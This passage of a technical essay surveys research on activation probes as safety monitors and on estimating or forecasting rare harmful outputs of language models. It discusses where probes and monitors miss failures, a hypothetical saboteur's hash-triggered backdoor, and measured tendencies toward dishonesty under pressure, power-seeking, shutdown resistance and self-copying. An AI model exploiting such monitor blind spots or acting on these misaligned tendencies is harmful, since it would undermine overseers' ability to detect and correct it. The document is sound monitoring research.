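### Training on a handful of bad examples

A company with a rare fault will have very few bad emails to train a probe on and plenty of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless examples help. They trained probes on Google's Gemma-2-9b to recognize spam in a collection of Enron emails, and on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to recognize answers in which the model gives in to pressure and contradicts what it knows. For the Llama probes, they kept only examples where the model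 knew the right answer, so that the probes would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

For each number of positive examples (spam or dishonest answers), they compared two training sets. One had equally many negatives, while the other had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. They weighted the linear probe's training loss to make up for the imbalance. These are the average effects of the extra negatives on the five types of probe with the highest AUROC:

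| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives help most when positives are very scarce, except for honesty, where the gain in detection doesn't shrink as positives become more plentiful. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since a company with ten positives couldn't know in advance which five types of probe would do best.

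Adding spam written by a language model also helped. Doubling the number of positives this way raised detection by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling it with real spam. Generating 10 or 20 times as much spam hurt performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and up, and found that probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples. But the trend wasn't steady. On text messages, for example, some probes did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one.

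In the main tests, the positives came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the results show that a few examples can be enough to detect others from the same dataset. The only test on a different kind of spam used text messages, and the extra negatives lowered detection in that test. Positives also made up half of every test set, and the tests measured detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 1,000 times higher than one in 100,000. Spam was rare only in the probe's training data. The language model's own training data presumably included a lot about spam, but it might include little about a truly rare behavior.

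### When the inputs or the model change

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them mostly on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts that could run to about a million tokens. These are some of the results:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives on ordinary long prompts |
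|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weight for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens, so a 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/4,500 of the score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixes this but gives every long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cross the threshold. The window probe is a good compromise, and the work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. But 1.2 percent is still far too high for a stand-alone alarm if attacks are very rare. For this reason, the team counted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting thresholds.

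Probes can also become unreliable when the topic or wording changes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless message about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". In their tests, adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples also contain alarming words (such as a question about how to kill a Python process). A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared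 with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. The average false-positive rate can therefore be low even when users whose harmless prompts sound harmful get most of the false alarms.

Updating a model can make a probe's threshold produce many more false alarms, even if the inputs stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set thresholds at a 1 percent false-positive rate, then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case, an update to the Mistral-7B model raised it from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Detection also rose from 40 to 79 percent, but if one prompt in 100,000 were harmful, the share of alarms that were correct would still fall from about one in 2,600 to one in 19,000.

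In one other comparison, the alarm became too quiet. Detection fell from 74 to 37 percent, again with almost no change in AUROC.

This happens because an update can raise all the scores together. The ranking is preserved, so AUROC stays the same, but more harmless cases cross a fixed threshold. The effect should be worse for the strict thresholds that rare behavior requires. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations increases a 1 percent false-positive rate about 15-fold and a rate of one in 100,000 about 150-fold. Real updates also change the spread of the scores, so these figures are only a guide.

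A simple repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which requires no new labels. This brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. However, resetting doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, and for a false-positive target of one in 100,000, the company would need hundreds of thousands of stored prompts.

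### Does a probe catch anything the model doesn't?

A model that refuses a harmful request has, in effect, already detected it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use this as a baseline for 38 ways of reading harm from activations. For each of 15 models, they counted how many harmless prompts the model refused and set each probe's threshold to flag the same number. They then compared how many harmful prompts each caught. The prompts were reworded, so that many harmful ones sounded innocent and many harmless ones sounded harmful. The median model refused about 4.5 percent of the harmless prompts, and these are the median detection rates:

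| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier using word counts | 24% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Linear classifier using text embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard, a published method, compares a prompt's activations with the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. Using activations from just before the reply, it seems to identify harmful prompts better than the model's own behavior does. But those activations also contain the model's decision about whether to refuse, so the researchers checked whether the method was detecting harmfulness or that decision.

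One test compared pairs of models on prompts that only one of the two refused. If Latent Guard measured only how harmful a prompt is, it would rank these prompts the same way in both models, and that ranking couldn't match both models' refusals. Scores read just before the reply tended to follow each model's own refusals, but scores read at the end of the request mostly didn't. Of the 38 readings, every one that clearly beat the model's behavior also followed its decisions.

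Part of the remaining gain arises because the researchers identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words. The 44 percent therefore partly reflects a better count of refusals.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows that a probe's overall detection rate can hide poor detection of the harmful requests a model answers. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, one probe caught 71 percent of the indirectly worded harmful requests that the model refused, but only 22 percent of those it answered. If a model refused 90 percent of such requests, the probe would catch 66 percent overall, but still only 22 percent of those the model answered. Combining monitors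 helped little. In 15 of 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

Probes had an advantage in one part of Mishra and colleagues' test. When the threshold was set using only harmless prompts with alarming words, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class had a detection rate 47 percentage points higher than that of the model's refusals. Classifiers trained on the text of the same examples barely improved on the refusals. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59 percent of a different group of harmless prompts. Gao's results are also mixed. Adding activations to word-based features raised detection of high-stakes conversations from 38 to 64 percent, but adding them to a stronger text-based monitor did not improve its predictions of which agents would obey malicious instructions.

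The mail sorter never refuses anything, so a probe should be compared with the sorter's own confidence. If the sorter gives the missed gas leaks a 40 percent chance of being urgent, the company could lower the cutoff for "urgent" instead of using a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) made this kind of comparison for hallucinations and found that measures of output confidence beat activation probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The probes' advantage was that they could raise an alarm before the model had written anything.

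A probe is worth adding if it catches failures that neither the model's own behavior nor a text classifier reveals. It can also be worth adding if it does no better than they do but works sooner or with less compute. An overall detection rate doesn't show whether a probe meets either condition.

### Rare cases and unlabeled kinds

Suppose the company has labeled 20 gas-leak emails that the sorter missed because of pasted error logs. The next such email is a rare case of a known kind. A probe has a reasonable chance of catching it, especially if the new email resembles the old ones. But the failures on long prompts show that a probe can easily fail in a new setting, even on a familiar kind of request.

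Now suppose that forwarded calendar invitations also suppress the alarm and nobody has noticed. This failure has no labels, so the company doesn't train the probe to detect it. A linear probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weight vector $w$, and as Tsatsos notes, changes in any perpendicular direction don't affect it. An unfamiliar failure could therefore change the activations greatly without setting off the alarm. The company also can't measure how often the probe detects this failure, because it has no examples to test on.

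A probe for a broader concept might catch it anyway. The company could train one on ordinary examples to recognize emails about physical danger, and raise an alarm whenever the probe detects danger but the sorter labels the email "not urgent". This would work for calendar invitations if the activations still represent the danger and the model fails only at a later step. McKenzie and colleagues, whose high-stakes probes are similarly broad, warn that someone still has to decide in advance which concepts to monitor, and that overlooking one leaves a blind spot.

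If a failure fits no concept on the list, the company would have to search for examples or flag emails that the model processes unusually. Once it had found a few examples, it could train a probe on them and its many harmless emails to detect similar failures.

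## How can the probability of an output too rare to sample be estimated?

A probe can flag missed gas leaks, but the company can't estimate how many leaks to expect by counting the probe's alarms, because most of them are false. The company could instead run the sorter on random emails and count the failures. But if the sorter fails once in a billion emails, even the largest sample the company can practically run is unlikely to contain a failure. *Low-probability estimation* is the problem of estimating the probability of an event this rare.

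Wu and Hilton define the problem for any yes-or-no check on a model's output, but their experiments use the simplest one, which is whether the next token is a particular target token $t$. If $M_i(x)$ is the raw score, or logit, that the model gives token $i$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\,]$$

Random sampling estimates the probability of $t$ as the fraction of $n$ sampled inputs that produce it. If the true probability is $p$, the relative standard error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within 10 percent takes about 100 billion samples. With 65,536 samples, the chance of seeing $t$ even once is about 1 in 150,000 if $p$ is $10^{-10}$ and 1 in 1.5 quadrillion if $p$ is $10^{-20}$, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero in both cases.

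### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favors the rare event, then reweights them to recover the true probability. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one. Then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. An input that $q$ makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth as much.

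Suppose one email in a million contains an error log, and the sorter fails on every such email. The engineers build a test distribution in which half the emails contain logs. Each log email then has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. If the sorter fails on 50 of 100 test emails, the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.000002 / 100$, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

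Suppose that calendar invitations also make the sorter fail, that one email in 100,000 contains one, and that the engineers don't know this. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But a sample of 100 test emails will include an invitation only about once in 2,000 tries, so the engineers will nearly always report one in a million. When an invitation does turn up, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate to about 2 percent. The method is still *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but a single estimate will be far off.

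So everything depends on choosing a good $q$. Wu and Hilton test two ways of building one automatically.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) makes a token more common at a given position if it tends to raise the target's logit there. For position $i$, the new distribution is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to having token $x_i$ at position $i$, averaged over inputs drawn from $q$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly $q$ favors high-scoring tokens. Since the scores and $q$ depend on each other, the algorithm starts with the original distribution and updates both in turn, over 256 batches of 256 inputs.

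This is gradient attribution averaged over many inputs and used to guide a search, so it has trouble with interactions like the one in the two-trigger model. If the pair adds 100 to the target's logit and each trigger appears independently in one input in 1,000, the average gradient for each trigger is only 0.1. With $T = 1$ and no sampling noise, each trigger's score converges to about 0.11, making the trigger only 12 percent more common.

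*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the algorithm takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and then accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to $q(x)$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. In the example with two triggers, the walk will sometimes land on one of them by chance. The gradient for the other then jumps to 100, so the walk is likely to find the pair.

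### Turning 65,536 samples into four billion

Importance sampling can only count failures that it finds. Wu and Hilton's alternative, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the probability of a failure without searching for one. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

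The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates the chance that the gap closes. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) is more elaborate:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activation vector just before the model converts it into logits.
2. Rescale these vectors so that all directions have the same spread and are uncorrelated.
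3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output $t$. Its direction is roughly the easiest way to reach the target.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs, and report the fraction of combinations that would produce $t$.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when two numbers $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 8. One input gives $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, and another gives $a = 0$ and $b = 4$. Neither pair adds up to more than 8, but the first $a$ plus the second $b$ is 9. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ combinations, so $2^{16}$ inputs give $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. The algorithm can count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one, because for each $b$, the values of $a$ that work form a single interval. It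 sorts the $a$ values once, then looks up how many fall inside each interval.

QLD helps more when the two parts contribute more evenly. Wu and Hilton calculate this for an idealized case where $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed. To estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$, QLD needs about 32,000 samples if the parts contribute equally, 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one part matters, which is no better than random sampling.

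The weak point is the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent, because rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If $a$ is distributed symmetrically around zero and $b$ is always $a^2$, the two are uncorrelated even though $a$ determines $b$. QLD would still combine a large $a$ with a small $b$, and might report a positive probability for an output the model can never produce. This is a problem in practice too. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then leveled off, still behind importance sampling. More samples would have fixed an uneven split, but they can't make $a$ and $b$ independent.

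### Which method estimates best?

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, random Spanish tokens and fragments of Python. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found those probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs. They then allowed each method roughly $2^{16}$ model runs.

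They scored the estimates with Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $r$ and the estimate is $\hat r$, the loss is

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio, so an error on a very rare token counts as much as the same relative error on a commoner one. It is harsher on underestimates: an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that, among other things, replaces zeros with a small positive number. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

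| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to logit gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, and the fitted bell curve barely beats the constant. ITGIS is best on the one-layer model, but its loss grows with model size, and MHIS does much better than ITGIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton explain this by saying that larger models are less linear and depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. The trend is based on only three models, but it fits how the two algorithms work.

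Even the best of these estimates are rough. A method that overestimated every probability elevenfold, or underestimated every one about fourfold, would also get a loss of around 1.48. The loss also varied widely between the distributions being averaged. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that set up a simple pattern for the model to continue, but 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where no method did much better than a constant estimate. On Spanish tokens, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes.

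### Nine steps of one in ten

A probability of $10^{-9}$ is hard to estimate, but a probability of one in ten is easy, and $10^{-9}$ is nine factors of one in ten multiplied together. *Multilevel splitting* uses this fact. It defines a score that measures how close a case is to the rare event, and a series of rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is the event itself. With $L_0 = -\infty$,

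$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\text{score} \ge L_k \mid \text{score} \ge L_{k-1})$$

The procedure starts with 2,000 random cases and sets the first threshold so that 10 percent pass. It discards the rest and copies those that passed until there are 2,000 again. Because the copies are identical, it then makes many small random changes to each one, rejecting any change that takes the case back below the threshold. This gives a new sample of cases that are all past the first threshold. The procedure sets the next threshold so that 10 percent of these pass, and repeats. If the nine steps were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 20 percent. Random sampling would need about 25 billion cases to be as precise.

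In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a language model's activations. Earlier researchers had used it on the inputs of image classifiers, where pixels can be nudged slightly. Text is harder to nudge, but activations are continuous. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. About 40 percent of cases survive each step, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 steps. Each step involves 900 nudges per case.

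The nudges need a rule for which activations are plausible, or they would lead to values that no input produces. Parulekar and Liu get this rule by fitting a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to activations from ordinary inputs. In a small check with 12 hexadecimal targets, their distribution gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for 8 percent of the targets, while a bell curve did so for 92 percent. The method avoids QLD's recombination of samples but has to assume a shape for the tail, where ordinary inputs provide hardly any data to check that assumption. It can also count activations that no real text would cause.

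### Is it worse to guess too low or too high?

Parulekar and Liu object to the curve that Wu and Hilton fitted to the estimates, because fitting it requires knowing the true probabilities. A company with a real model wouldn't know them. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so that no adjustment is necessary:

$$B(r, \hat r) = \int_r^{\hat r} \frac{t - r}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

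The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite. They multiply the result by $r^{\alpha-2}$ so that, apart from a slight distortion due to $\varepsilon$, the same relative error costs the same at every level of rarity. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both cost about 3. At $\alpha = 2$ the loss is nearly identical to Itakura–Saito, so underestimates cost more. These are the average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark:

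| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha=1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha=2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although it only ties with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD does best when underestimates are penalized more, because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and a loss with $\alpha = 2$ penalizes overestimates less. The mail company should prefer QLD when deciding whether to trust the sorter with gas leaks, since an underestimate could lead to deaths. It might prefer splitting if every high estimate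 sets off an expensive investigation.

The importance sampling methods, which came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now come last. They often find no triggering input for the rarest tokens and return zero, and nothing now corrects those zeros. But the size of their losses means little. At $\alpha = 2$, estimating zero for one token with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ gives a loss of about 30 million, and that figure depends almost entirely on the choice of $\varepsilon$. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD's code, which improved its results.

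Uncertain brute-force probabilities and unequal running times also complicate the comparison between splitting and QLD. At $10^{-9}$, even $2^{32}$ runs produce only about four hits, so the brute-force estimate has a standard error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. Its advantage was mainly on the rarer targets, while QLD did better on the least rare ones in the two- and four-layer models. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

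### When nobody can find a triggering input

The two experiments don't settle whether searching for triggers is better than modeling activations. Search did better on small models when zero estimates were corrected, but worse without the correction, because it depends on finding a trigger and had found none for some tokens.

Wu and Hilton describe a case in which importance sampling would fail, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular result. Changing one letter of the input changes the output completely, so finding an input whose hash is close to the target doesn't help find one that matches. However long importance sampling ran, its estimate would stay at zero. Yet anyone who knows what the model computes can estimate the probability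 without sampling. The outputs behave as if they were random, so each one has a probability of about $2^{-256}$, or one in $10^{77}$.

That estimate comes from knowing the mechanism, which is why the example matters for interpretability. But an estimate that presumes independence can be wrong if the presumption is false. Suppose a saboteur has built a mail sorter that fails whenever the hash of the subject line matches a stored value. Treating the hash as random gives a failure probability of one in $10^{77}$. But if the saboteur got the stored value by hashing a password, the sorter fails whenever that password is the subject line, which could be far more likely, and the saboteur can make it happen at will.

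QLD and splitting are a modest step in this direction. Both use internal activations, but only those from the very end of the network, and neither requires understanding how the model computed them. Wu and Hilton present QLD as an early proof of concept for methods that would deduce estimates from a model's structure.

Search is more useful than QLD for explaining a rare output, though the scores don't measure this. When importance sampling succeeds, it produces actual inputs that cause the output, and an engineer can then apply attribution to them or build a circuit for them, whereas QLD produces only a number. Search also resembles red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used as an importance sampler if the testers can compute how much more often it generates each input than the original distribution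 would.

Importance sampling loses its advantage to activation extrapolation when the aim is to make the rare output even rarer. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work from the Alignment Research Center, suggests training a model to lower its own estimated probability of misbehaving. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause misbehavior and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Lowering an estimate from activation extrapolation would be new, because it could reduce failures for which nobody has found an example. But training could also lower the estimate without lowering the true probability, by making the estimator's assumptions less accurate.

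### From single tokens to whole responses

The benchmark is much simpler than the failures that worry people. Its largest model has four layers, and it draws each input token independently, so most of the "English" inputs are strings of unrelated words. It also tests for a single output token, which a filter could easily block, as Wu and Hilton note, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens, none of them harmful alone. The formal problem does allow more complex events, such as an output that another model classifies as containing buggy code, but the estimate would then include that model's mistakes.

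Several groups have since studied whole responses. They fix the prompt and estimate the chance that the model samples a rare response, instead of the chance of a rare input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, and mostly matches brute-force sampling with a tenth of the samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk over possible completions, changing the text slightly at each step.

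Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They adjust the model's weights until it produces the rare response often, sample from the altered model, and reweight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. They tested this method on GPT-2 small and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters, mostly by estimating the chance that a particular token appears anywhere in a response. For probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included.

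Yang and colleagues needed the true probabilities to check their estimates. They got them from the probabilities that a language model computes at every step for every token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up the target token's probability at each step until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears, even from responses in which it never does. This makes the results trustworthy, but it also means that the token events could already be estimated well without the new method. The new method is more valuable for events that can't be estimated this way, but its estimates for those events are harder to verify.

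The method also needs a training signal before the event has appeared in any sample. For a token, that signal is the token's own probability. For an AI agent that deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, which assumes that somebody knows how the failure would happen. If the altered model learns one route to the failure and neglects others, the estimates can look stable and still be far too low, as with the engineers who tested only error logs. Yang and colleagues monitor how much the weights vary, but acknowledge that this can't reveal routes that never appear in the samples.

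*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies splitting to unfinished responses. The method periodically groups these responses, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. In one test, a small story-writing model turned an innocent opening into a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping the unfinished stories by how toxic they already looked was less efficient than random sampling, but grouping them first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity was about twice as efficient. The activations apparently carried some information about whether a story would turn toxic before the text showed it. The estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated.

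Liu and colleagues also tried models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the harmful answers they report for the 8-billion one had probabilities between 0.25 and 4 percent, which are high enough to estimate by random sampling. A more distinctive result is that their splitting estimates that used activations stayed accurate when the definition of "toxic" changed. After estimating the probability of a very toxic story, they lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. The splitting estimates were within about 2 percent, while estimates from two methods that had steered sampling toward the original definition were about 60 percent too low.

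## How often will a deployed model produce a rare harmful output?

Most methods for estimating the chance of a rare response hold the prompt fixed. A deployed model receives many different prompts, some far riskier than others. If $p(x_i)$ is the elicitation probability of query $x_i$, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the harmful behavior, then $n$ queries produce an average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

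harmful outputs. To forecast this number, a developer has to measure the risk within each query and also how much that risk varies across queries, including ones that nobody has sent yet.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-ranked token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6 percent with top-ranked tokens, but it reached only 64 percent with 10,000 samples, so a test with one answer per request would have rated the two models equally safe.

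A language model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many samples its mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63 percent of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. The judge's real error rate is probably much lower, since only 18 percent of requests ever produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B.

The risk also varied with the wording of a request. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it had a 19 percent chance. The second wording was the riskiest of 25 rewrites, none of them meant as an attack.

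### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

A developer might test 1,000 queries before release, but the riskiest of the next 100,000 is probably riskier than any of those. Jones and colleagues forecast that query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful output, from the pattern among the riskiest test queries. They don't need to see a harmful output first. For a specific output sentence, they can calculate even a tiny probability from the model's token probabilities.

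Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a straight line drawn through them would eventually give impossible values. The researchers therefore convert each probability into an *elicitation score*, which can rise without limit as $p$ approaches 1:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ should shrink by a constant factor with each fixed increase in $\psi$, at least for high scores:

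$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the score rises with $n$. One forecast that Jones and colleagues describe uses the growth from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent of 1,000 queries to predict the top 0.001 percent, which matters in a deployment of 100,000. With invented probabilities in the first two rows, it works like this:

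| One query in | Score exceeds | Elicitation probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.91 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 0.1 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which here halves the number of decimal places in the probability. Someone who sent the one-in-100,000 query ten times would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But a test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

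The result is only a rough guide. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. If the forecast probability is 0.1, the true probability could easily be 0.006 or close to 1.

They tested two kinds of behavior. For dangerous instructions, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics, and the researchers measured the probability of a particular revealing sentence or keyword. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that specialize a model for some job) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful output. For comparison,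 they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Behavior | Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous instructions | Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
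| Misaligned actions | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Share of system prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The bell curve does worse because it depends mostly on ordinary queries. It also underestimated the highest probability of dangerous instructions 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line.

Of the forecasts of that highest probability, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably don't matter, because some true values were as low as $10^{-30}$, and a forecast of $10^{-26}$ would lead to the same decision.

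The error for misaligned actions rises from 0.06 to 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the bad answer above one half. Those are the questions that need a forecast, so the 0.06 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

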